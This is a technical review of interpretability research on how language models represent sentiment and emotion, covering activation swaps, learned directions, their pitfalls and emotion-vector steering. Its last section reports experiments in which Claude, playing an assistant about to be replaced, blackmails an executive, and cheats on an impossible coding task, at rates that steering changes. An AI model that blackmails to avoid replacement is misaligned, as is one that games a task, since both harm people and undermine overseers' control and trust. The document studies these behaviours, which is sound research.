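Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term. They argue that natural activations usually vary partly along directions the next layer ignores, so a good direction will often have an ignored part too, and removing that part can make the direction look bad.

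Their example is the third unit of the tiny network. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They calculate that swapping only the second piece keeps 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the one unit responsible for the effect.

This result depends on scaling. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and if one stretches the remaining piece to that length, it keeps the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues suggest it would make the loss larger. The test cannot identify the right direction in this network with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the misleading direction v also keeps its full effect, and without it, v keeps 40%, twice as much as the third unit.

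There may be no right answer for the tiny network because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its hidden layer can produce an equivalent network in which v plays the role of the third unit. They think GPT-2 is different because a similar rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues consider the GPT-2 evidence weak as well. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the measure of preference can be misleading, because it drops by about 50% when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half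 the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

The comparison with the whole MLP is the best evidence for a dormant pathway, because it does not depend on how one divides the direction. If the MLP normally passed on the signal, copying everything it computed should have moved the preference in the same way as the learned direction. Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about another experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, and it may fail on any other. A "desperate" direction trained on one stuck run and one calm run would have the same weakness.

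### Pushing activations outside their natural range

In the tiny network, the swap produced the activation (0, 1, −1), which no input can produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often create such states. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, r√2 from the centre. They also found that three common methods shifted language models' activations away from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of features), and DAS.

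Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. But it can also change a decision through a unit that is never active in ordinary runs. One of their examples uses a difference between averages, which is how researchers usually build emotion vectors. In terms of the coding task, the desperate activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the calm ones are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network cheats if any of three later units is above zero:

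- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

One desperate activation switches on unit 1 and the other switches on unit 2. The calm activations switch on none of the units, and no natural activation switches on unit 3. The desperate average minus the calm average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the first calm activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which leaves units 1 and 2 at zero and raises unit 3 to 0.5. The network then cheats, but through a unit that neither desperate activation switches on. Moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of the two desperate ones, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), sets all three units to zero, and the cheating stops.

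Adding the same vector to the other calm activation switches on unit 1, which ordinary desperation can also switch on. An emotion vector could therefore work through a natural route on some prompts and an unnatural one on others, and averaging over prompts would hide the difference. Grant and colleagues also describe altered states that look harmless in one context but change the answer in another, so they recommend testing interventions in varied contexts.

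Researchers rarely know which route an intervention has taken. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal states. Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successes depended on them. In one task, where the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king", they trained DAS on models with the more easily detected kinds of pathway. Those pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes.

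Measuring how far an altered activation lies from the nearest natural ones did not expose these cases. In the pronoun task, successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than other successes did. A more effective test reruns the model while keeping each later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. When individual units had left their normal range, this test ranked a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time (chance is 50%). When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models.

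Liu and Chen then applied the test to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search on a subject–verb agreement task. For that search, Liu and Chen had prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Unnatural routes that the test can detect therefore seem rare in most of these models, but a search that cannot use the natural route may find an unnatural one. The test could have missed routes that consist of unusual combinations.

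### Maps that can fit anything

The readers and writers in the last three sections were linear. More flexible ones can make a network appear to follow a causal model unrelated to how it works. Imagine a network whose activation is a single number h, and which cheats whenever h is above zero. In an absurd causal model of this network, the network stores whether the prompt has an even or odd number of letters, and reverses its choice if the stored value does not match the prompt. In ordinary runs the stored value always matches, so the absurd model predicts every choice correctly.

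To also pass the swap test, a map must treat each natural activation as a code for a prompt and its stored value. It can then assign unused numbers to combinations of prompt and value that never occur naturally.

| Prompt | Letters | Natural h | Natural choice | h after swapping the stored value | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no failures | even | −2 | honest | 3 | cheats |
| B, no failures | odd | −1 | honest | 4 | cheats |
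| C, many failures | even | 1 | cheats | −3 | honest |
| D, many failures | odd | 2 | cheats | −4 | honest |

Suppose A is the base and B is the source. The absurd model predicts that A with the stored value "odd" will cheat. The map's code for this combination is 3, which is above zero, so the network cheats. Every other swap also matches the model's prediction, so the IIA is 100%, even though the network never counts letters.

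Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version. With no limit on the map, one can match any algorithm to any network, with perfect IIA for swaps between real inputs, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
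- The steps of the algorithm can follow the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the correct outputs for the task when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption lets the map recover the entire prompt from the activation, and the third means activations exist for the unnatural combinations. Sutter and colleagues argue the assumptions are reasonable for language models, although the third can fail in theory.

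The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations had worked less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. With the more flexible map, this difference between layers disappeared. The map also reached an IIA of more than 80% on a network with random weights.

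The results on language models were more extreme. In a version of the task with Mary and John, the map reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A high score from such a map is therefore no evidence that the model performs the task in the proposed way, or even that it can perform the task.

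The learned maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the test names had not appeared in training. An ordinary split into training and test data would have missed this failure. The equivalent test for an emotion reader and writer is to hold out whole topics and kinds of situation, and to repeat the evaluation on a model with random weights.

Restricting the map to rotations rules out lookup tables like the one above. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's improvement at the task and came close to perfect only late in training. But the restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear way, although in 2025 they knew of no such causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues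 call this a dilemma because a linear map may miss a real variable, while a more flexible map may find one that isn't there, and they know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved that an invertible linear map can join a direction that separates two groups of inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output, provided the groups are tightly clustered and far enough apart. Unlike the units in a dormant pathway, both directions may be active and useful in ordinary runs. In Pythia, the researchers linked the gender of a sentence's subject to the number of its verb, so that swapping in a feminine subject favoured "are" over "is", although English has no such rule. They found the link with a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. Plain rotations controlled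 the output less well, so the tighter restriction helped, but a version of the proof covers rotations under stricter conditions.

In another of their experiments, a map used the topic of a text, food or entertainment, to control the sentiment of the output. The reader in such a pair detects the topic, and the writer pushes along a direction for sentiment. Similarly, if most of the desperate texts in a test for desperation were about programming, the reader could detect programming instead of desperation.

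One can check whether a model uses such a link by deleting the plane that contains both directions. The researchers did this in Llama 3.1 8B, where a swap had appeared to control whether the model carried a one when adding two-digit numbers. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model could add almost as well without the supposed carrying variable, although other parts of the model may have compensated, as with any deletion. In a test for desperation, the experimenter would need to delete the whole plane from the stuck run, because deleting only the learned direction could stop the cheating for the wrong reason, as it did in the three-unit network.

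## Experiments that copy sentiment and emotion from one text to another

Most experiments on sentiment and emotion copy a state from one text about people's opinions or feelings (the source) to another (the base), then test whether the model names the source's emotion instead of the base's. These experiments use ordinary language models, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, so researchers can't check by hand whether a swap moved the right thing, as they can in a toy network.

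### A direction for good and bad

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 small and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote short positive and negative film reviews from a template and had the models complete "This movie is". In a positive review, the writer finds the film "incredible" and "enjoyed" it, and a negative review has negative words in both places.

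The researchers looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. One method subtracted the average activation at negative adjectives from the average at positive ones, and another grouped the activations into two clusters without using labels. Only DAS used the model's answers, learning a direction by training on the output after a swap. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, all five methods, including DAS, found similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 to each other, where 1 means identical, and at most 0.02 to a random direction.

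The team then swapped scores along each direction between positive and negative reviews in Pythia-1.4b. They measured how far each swap moved the model's preference between positive and negative words towards its preference on the review that supplied the score, with 100% meaning all the way. Swapping along the DAS direction moved the preference 109.8% of the way and reversed every answer. Using the difference between averages moved it 73.9% and reversed 82% of answers, and using a random direction moved it 0.4% and reversed none.

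The directions also worked on real one-sentence reviews, though less well. The DAS direction reversed 53.5% of answers, the difference-between-averages direction reversed 17.4%, and a random direction reversed 0.6%.

The researchers tested whether Pythia-2.8b relies on the direction in real, unaltered reviews by deleting it at every token and layer. They used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Deleting the direction lowered accuracy to 62%, while deleting random directions changed it by less than 1%.

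Much of the sentiment information was stored at the commas. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average comma activation lowered it by 19 points, without using a learned direction. The similar drops suggest that the direction captures most of what the commas contribute to the task. Since a comma has no sentiment of its own, the model must have stored a summary there and read it later.

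A similar summary appeared in stories about two characters, one who loves parties and one who hates them. The model had to predict whether one of the characters felt excited or nervous about a gala. With attention patterns held fixed, swapping the information that attention reads from the commas weakened the model's preference by 37%, and swapping the information it reads from the phrases before the commas weakened that preference by 38%.

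### Thirteen emotions in ten models

A direction from good to bad cannot distinguish fear from anger. Tak and colleagues tested finer distinctions using the event descriptions they had used to train their readers. The dataset, crowd-enVENT, contains 6,800 descriptions, each labelled with the emotion its writer reported. "A housemate came at me with a knife" is an example of fear. The prompt showed two solved examples and a new description, and ended with "Answer:".

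The researchers tested ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and compared only the scores for the 13 emotion labels. The models matched the writer's own label at least about 40% of the time. Human readers match it about 50% of the time, and guessing would give about 7%. For the swaps, the researchers used only the descriptions that each model had labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model.

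The experiment used a source text and a base text with different emotions. The source's activation at the last token was copied into the model's run on the base text, over a window of five neighbouring layers. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the source's label.

In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, copying the residual stream had no effect in early layers but succeeded at a high rate from about layer 10 onwards. Copying only the attention outputs worked in layers 9 to 11 and largely failed elsewhere, and copying only the MLP outputs worked in slightly later layers. The other models also had a band of middle layers where such copies worked. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention in these layers moves emotional information from the description to the last token, where the MLPs process it. Layer 9 is also the first layer where the last token attends strongly to the emotional words.

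Narrower windows worked less well, but success still peaked at layer 10. Some failed swaps changed the label to an emotion similar to the source's.

The team found the same location with knockouts, which replace an activation with zeros or random numbers. Accuracy fell most when they knocked out attention around layer 10. Knocking out a later layer's attention at every token had little effect, apparently because the model had already gathered the necessary information.

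As a control, the model had to give the first word of the description instead of the emotion. The last layers mattered most for this task, so the model doesn't settle every kind of answer in layers 9 to 11. But these layers might hold a choice among the 13 labels rather than an emotion, and the control doesn't rule this out because the first-word task doesn't require that choice.

The location also depends on the text and the model. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 vignettes that convey an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. In three models, swaps among ordinary descriptions with emotion words succeeded 75% to 87.5% of the time, while swaps among the vignettes succeeded 45% to 62.5% of the time. An attention layer counted as critical if knocking it out lowered accuracy by more than 20%. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, only one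 of the 16 attention layers was critical for ordinary descriptions, but 12 were critical for the vignettes. In models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, at most one was critical for either kind of text. The narrow band in the small Llama may therefore arise partly because the model uses emotion words as a shortcut.

### Changing the reason for an emotion

Tak and colleagues also changed emotions indirectly, using appraisal theory from psychology, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event, including whether it was pleasant and who caused it. For example, a person feels sad about a loss that was nobody's fault, but guilty if they caused it. Strengthening a model's representation of "self-agency" should therefore move its answer from sadness towards guilt.

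The people who wrote the descriptions had also rated their events on such appraisals. The researchers trained a linear reader to predict each rating, removed whatever its direction shared with the other appraisals, and added the remainder to the activation at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B. They give the most detail on "other-agency", the judgement that someone else caused the event. Raising it produced more anger, and lowering it produced more guilt. Raising pleasantness produced more joy and pride. Raising pleasantness while lowering other-agency produced more pride and removed joy altogether, as one would expect for a pleasant event that nobody else caused.

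In earlier layers, the edits changed the answers in ways that didn't fit the theory, and in the last layers they had little effect.

These predictions came from psychology, so a reader and writer with swapped labels would probably have failed the test. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the result may only show that adding "other-agency" added some "anger". In the dataset, someone else was usually to blame for the events that made people angry, and the model's directions for appraisals overlapped with its directions for emotions until the final layers. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only correlate with emotions. An experimenter could remove every emotion direction from the appraisal vector before adding it, and see whether guilt and anger still change as predicted.

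### What a copied state carries

After "Answer:", the model is about to write an emotion word. The state at that token could contain a judgement about the event or the upcoming word itself, such as "sadness". Copying either would make the swap succeed. Tak and colleagues say success is expected in the final layers, because the residual stream there is close to the output. It is harder to tell what the state contains around layer 10.

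*Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes a way to test whether a copied state carries the question or the answer when a model looks up information. The source and base texts have different passages and different questions, and the experimenter copies the state at the last token from the source to the base. In Pythia-2.8b, copying before layer 13 left the base's answer unchanged. Copying at a range of middle layers made the model answer the source's question using the base's passage. Copying after layer 27 made it give the source's answer.

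The same shift occurs in a model that answers questions about images. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports that copying the state at the final colon moved an intermediate pointer in layers 23 to 29 and transferred the letter of the source's answer from layer 30 on.

In the emotion experiments, both prompts contain the same question, and the answer for the source text is its emotion, so copying the emotion and copying the answer would have the same effect. Listing the emotions as lettered options, in a different order in each prompt, could separate the two. Suppose sadness is option B in the source prompt and option D in the base prompt. The model should then answer D in the base run if the copied state carries sadness, and B if it carries the finished answer.

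In another test, Keeman copied activations from ordinary descriptions of one emotion into runs on vignettes about a different one, such as rage into grief. All 17 swaps "succeeded" in each of the three models. Keeman concludes that the copied state signalled only that something emotional was happening, and that the model then recognised the vignette's own emotion. This conclusion holds only if the model answered "grief". But Keeman defines success as a shift towards the source's emotion, which would mean that rage did transfer. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the copied state carried a specific emotion.

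*From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Shu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break activations at the last token into features with short descriptions, in three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Features for syntax appeared first, then features for concepts and situations, and features for emotions only in later layers. They argue that emotion readers succeed in the middle layers because they detect situations that go with an emotion. A swap there might therefore move a situation, such as "a death in the family", which later layers turn into "sadness".

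This is plausible, but their prompt also asks for an emotion word, so some of the late emotion features may represent the word the model is about to write. The feature descriptions and category assignments also came largely from automated methods.

### How a part can do more than the whole

Copying a learned direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole activation that contains it, as in the MLP of GPT-2 small. Tanyel and Ayvaz judge such effects against whole-state patching, which copies the whole activation at a site without any learned components. Its effect therefore shows how much the site normally passes on.

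These experiments measure effects as a percentage of the total effect, which is the change in the model's preference when the whole input text changes. Copying every position of one layer reproduces the total effect exactly, because everything the later layers receive then comes from the source text. Copying the final state, from which the model picks the next word, also reproduces it exactly. The 109.8% for the sentiment direction is therefore puzzling, because copying a single direction seemed to have a larger effect than copying the complete layer that contains it.

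Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how swapping part of a state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. They proved that if you split a state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole, ignoring curvature in how the output responds. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts combined shift the output in the opposite direction.

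For example, suppose that changing a review from positive to negative changes the activation by (1, 0), and that the preference for "terrible" rises by the sum of the changes in the activation's two entries. Swapping the whole state raises this preference by 1. Now suppose we swap only the component along the direction d = (0.92, 0.38), which has length 1.

- The change has a score of 0.92 along d, so the swap adds 0.92 × d = (0.85, 0.35).
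- The preference rises by 0.85 + 0.35 = 1.20.
- The rest of the change is (1, 0) − (0.85, 0.35) = (0.15, −0.35), which would lower the preference by 0.20.

The extra 0.20 comes from the second entry. Changing the review doesn't affect this entry, but the swap along d raises it, and the rest of the change would lower it again. If the preference depended only on the second entry, swapping the whole state would do nothing, but a swap along the diagonal would still raise the preference by 0.5, which is the pattern of a dormant pathway.

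DAS tends to find directions like d because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer. On the film-review template in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction in the final state moved the preference by 2.98 times the total effect. In six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

The gap can also be large inside the network. At the verb in layer 10 of the same Qwen model, copying the whole state produced 0.09 of the total effect, while copying the learned direction produced 0.86 of it.

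### Changing only the training objective

To test whether the excess came from the network or from training, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS again from the same starting directions. The new objective penalised any distance from the total effect, whereas the original always rewarded a larger effect. They compared the two objectives at the final state in 14 models, using tasks mostly about grammar and facts.

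With the usual objective, the learned direction's effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, with a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. With the new objective, the median distance from the total effect was 3.0%. Directions for the sentiment templates were first trained for fewer steps and were further from the total effect, but longer training brought them within 4.4%.

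Inside the network, a single site normally passes on only part of the total effect, so an objective aimed at the total effect still overshot. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead aimed it at the effect of copying the whole state at that site, the result stayed close to this target. The same site can therefore produce very different effects depending on the target chosen. A difference between averages, with no training on the output, also came close to the whole-state effect on most tasks, which is encouraging for emotion vectors built the same way. However, they tested only swaps, not steering.

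They also reran the published sentiment experiment. In Pythia-1.4b, the DAS direction scored 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the original score of 109.8% is not good evidence that the direction did more than the whole layer. Across seven models, scores ran from 79.0% to 198.8%, and none was reliably above 100%. The highest score, in Pythia-410m, would have been reliably above 100% without a correction for the small sample.

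The training objective cannot fully explain these scores, because the original code trained the direction by swapping only at the adjective but tested it by swapping at every position. The main finding about sentiment doesn't depend on the extra 9.8%.

### Comparing a learned direction with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction.

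1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole state has no clear effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

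They also recommend repeating the swap with attention patterns fixed to those of the base run, to see whether the direction works by changing where the model attends. The table gives results from Qwen2.5-0.5B as multiples of the total effect. The first three rows use the film-review template, with a review whose writer calls a film "sweet" and says they "cherished" it. The last row uses a sentence about how someone felt on hearing a doctor say "vaccination".

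| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 0.43 |

At "sweet", copying the direction alone shifts the answer about as much as copying the whole state. At "cherished", most of the direction's effect disappears when attention is held fixed. At "very", copying the direction shifts the answer even though copying the whole state has almost no effect, so this shift is not evidence that the network uses that site.

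IIA can miss such differences because it stops rising once every answer has changed. But the comparison measures only the size of an effect, so it cannot detect a wrong label. Reordering the answer options or checking predictions from appraisal theory could test whether the label is right.

### Naming an emotion and acting on it

Pythia-2.8b very probably uses this sentiment state to judge reviews. The direction works on real reviews, deleting it makes the model worse at judging them, and deleting it at the commas does about as much damage as replacing the whole activation there.

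The swaps show that, for the 13 emotions, the last token in the middle layers carries information that determines the label. This information could represent an emotion, a type of situation or a choice of word.

Even a perfect result would show only how the model labels a person's emotion. A model could use a "desperate" pattern to describe a programmer who has failed five times, but not use it when deciding whether to cheat. Testing that decision would require swapping the pattern into a calm coding run.

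*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) goes beyond labels to examine emotional expression. Switching off components linked to an emotion sharply lowered the emotion scores, while switching off random components barely changed them. Adding emotion vectors to the emotion-linked components raised the scores on prompts that did not ask for emotion. But the vectors were averages over many texts, so this test lacks the main advantage of a swap, which is that the inserted value comes from one natural run.

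## Experiments that read emotion vectors and then steer with them

Most researchers testing whether an emotional state changes what a model does, and not only how it labels someone's feelings, have steered with emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the most extensive of these studies on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published it in April 2026. They read emotion vectors in unaltered runs, then added the same vectors and checked whether behaviour changed as the readings suggested.

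### Building 171 emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a student losing a scholarship, for a total of 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through actions, thoughts and circumstances. In one story about desperation, a man whose rent check has bounced takes his tablet and headphones to a pawn shop.

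The team ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They computed each emotion's vector by subtracting the average over all the emotions from the average for that emotion.

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of what the topics contribute. The readings were still sometimes affected by things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionless dialogues through the model and found the directions along which its activations varied most. They removed enough of these directions from every emotion vector to explain half the variance in those activations. For each direction u, scaled to length 1, this step replaces an emotion vector v with v − (u·v)u. The main findings also held without this step.

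The cleaning removes only confounds that vary in neutral dialogues, so a theme common in stories about desperation but absent from neutral dialogues would remain in the vector. Money trouble may be one such theme, because "bankrupt" is among the five words the "desperate" vector most directly promotes.

### Checking the readings on new text

Sofroniew and colleagues searched large collections of documents and conversations for the passages with the strongest reading for each emotion, and found that these passages illustrated that emotion. They also wrote 12 prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. One prompt, in which a user had no savings and an eviction notice, raised the "desperate" reading. All 12 raised the "loving" reading, perhaps because Claude was about to reply with sympathy.

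A stricter check used prompts that differed only in a number. In one pair, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, the early layers showed no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the dangerous dose, especially just before Claude's reply. A measure that detected only frightening words would not show this difference, since the other words are identical. The reading could still represent danger rather than terror, because the two go together in this example.

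The team tested steering separately. Adding an emotion vector after the words "He feels" made the matching emotion word more likely and other emotion words less likely. When the prompt was "What just happened?", the steered model didn't invent events from the stories, so the vectors were not simply inserting the stories' plots.

### Readings that predict the effect of steering

These researchers came closest to a full round trip in a study of preferences. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful work to dangerous crimes, and asked Claude which activity in each pair it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. From the answers they computed an Elo score for each activity, using a rating system from chess in which a win raises a player's score, and raises it more if the opponent is strong. Being trusted with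 something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

Next, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and read all the emotion vectors at the words describing that activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74.

If the patterns influence preference rather than only correlate with it, adding the "blissful" pattern to an activity should raise its score, and adding the "hostile" pattern should lower it. To test this, the researchers split the activities in half and steered only at the words describing activities in one half, at a dose of 0.5. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303.

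They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. For each emotion, they calculated the correlation between its readings and the Elo scores in unaltered runs, and the average change in score when they steered with its vector. Across the 35 emotions, the correlation between these two quantities was 0.85.

This design has two advantages over most steering experiments. First, the prediction comes from runs without steering and differs from one emotion to the next, so general damage to the model could not produce the pattern. Second, the model answers with a single letter, so the vector cannot affect the answer through text the steered model has already written. The next section discusses this problem in longer outputs.

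However, the result doesn't show that the vectors have the right emotion names. Swapping the names "blissful" and "hostile" would leave each vector's c(e) and s(e) unchanged, so the correlation would still be 0.85. The evidence for the names comes from the earlier checks against stories and prompts.

### One axis or 35 emotions?

A single axis from bad to good could produce a correlation across 35 emotions. Suppose Claude's preference depends only on the activation's score along one direction p, and three emotion vectors of length 1 overlap with p as follows.

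| Vector | Overlap with p | Change along p at a dose of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| blissful | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| surprised | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| hostile | −0.7 | −0.35 |

(The last column assumes a typical activation has length 1.) Steering changes preference in proportion to the overlap. The readings also follow preference more closely when the overlap is larger, at least if activations vary about equally in every direction. The two measures would then agree across all the emotions even though the model used only p.

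The published data fit this explanation fairly well. Claude also rated how pleasant each emotion is, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with c(e). The researchers conclude that valence accounts for much of the link between the vectors and preference. They also chose the 35 emotions to cover both strongly positive and strongly negative correlations, which tends to raise the overall correlation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that valence can affect Claude's choices, but much weaker evidence that bliss, pride and calm each have their own effect. Repeating the test after removing the shared good–bad direction from every vector would show whether they do.

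Claude's refusal of harmful requests also contributes to the readings' success. The correlation between "blissful" readings and Elo scores, recomputed from the scores listed in the paper, falls from about 0.71 to about 0.49 without the 16 activities in the "misaligned" and "unsafe" categories. Claude may reject those activities for reasons that have little to do with bliss. Some harmless activities also fit poorly. Boring work had one of the higher "blissful" readings but an Elo score of only 1,159, while admitting uncertainty had the highest Elo score, 2,885, with a reading close to zero.

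The effect sizes also suggest that the "blissful" pattern explains only a small part of Claude's ordinary preferences, unless strong steering has far less effect per unit than weak steering. The "blissful" reading ranged from −0.019 for helping with a mass-casualty attack to 0.038 for brainstorming, and these activities were about 1,500 Elo points apart. If the readings are cosine similarities, like others in the paper, the whole range without steering is less than 0.06 of a typical activation's length. Steering added 0.5 of that length, about nine times as much, but changed the scores by only 212 points.

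Sofroniew and colleagues repeated the study on the base model, the version of Claude trained only to predict text. The readings predicted the steering effects about as well there, with a correlation of 0.87, so the link seems to form before a model learns to act as an assistant. Later training changed some preferences but left the readings almost the same. For example, being free from human oversight fell from 23rd to 55th place among the 64 activities, while its "hostile" reading went from 0.012 to 0.011 and its "blissful" reading from 0.006 to about zero. Something other than these two patterns must have caused most of that fall.

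### Did steering change the option or the preference?

The experimenters added the vectors at the words describing an activity, so steering may have changed how the model interpreted those words. If the model processed "defraud elderly people" as "visit elderly people", it would choose that option more often without having a stronger preference for fraud.

Sofroniew and colleagues checked this by asking Claude to describe activities while they steered at the same words. With the "blissful" vector at a steering strength of 0.1, Claude still refused to help defraud elderly people. At 0.3 it still described the fraud, but called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5 the answer no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening someone's day. The "hostile" vector had a similar effect on a request about explaining science. At 0.3 the answer was contemptuous but still about science,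 and at 0.5 it contained only insults.

The preference test used a steering strength of 0.5, at which these descriptions lost their content. The researchers acknowledge that strong steering may confuse the model or degrade its perception of the input. They measured how preferences changed at other strengths for "blissful" and "hostile", but the correlation across 35 emotions comes from the highest strength. Repeating that comparison at 0.3 or below, and requiring the model to restate each activity correctly, would show how much of the correlation depends on the model misreading the activities.

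Even when the model describes the activity correctly, the steering may only attach a positive or negative evaluation to one option, since the other option in the same question had no vector added. The test is a good check of whether Claude uses the emotion at an option's words when choosing, but it doesn't put Claude as a whole into a blissful state.

The readings correlated with preference about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads there attend back to the two options and pick up their valence, which is one way such an evaluation could affect the choice. They didn't test those heads, but the results show that a layer's readings can track preference equally well even where steering has little effect.

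### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The same researchers then used scenarios in which Claude could misbehave. In one, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant at a company, and learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it. The executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair, so Alex could blackmail him. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

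They read the vectors in six versions of the scenario, with 50 runs of each. Versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readings, even at the last token before Claude began to respond. Blackmail can't have caused readings taken before the response, but the text also differed between versions. A more threatening email could raise the "desperate" reading and the rate of blackmail independently, just as five failed attempts could in the coding example.

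The steering experiments kept the starting text constant. The table gives the results for one blackmail scenario and one impossible coding task, which asked for a function that sums a list faster than Python can.

| Steering, at a dose of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 30% |
| towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
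| away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The steering strength was a tenth of that used in the preference study, and the text mostly remained coherent, so these results are less open to the objection that steering simply confused the model. The two vectors don't provide independent confirmation, though, because calm and desperation are near opposites, and steering away from one may steer towards the other.

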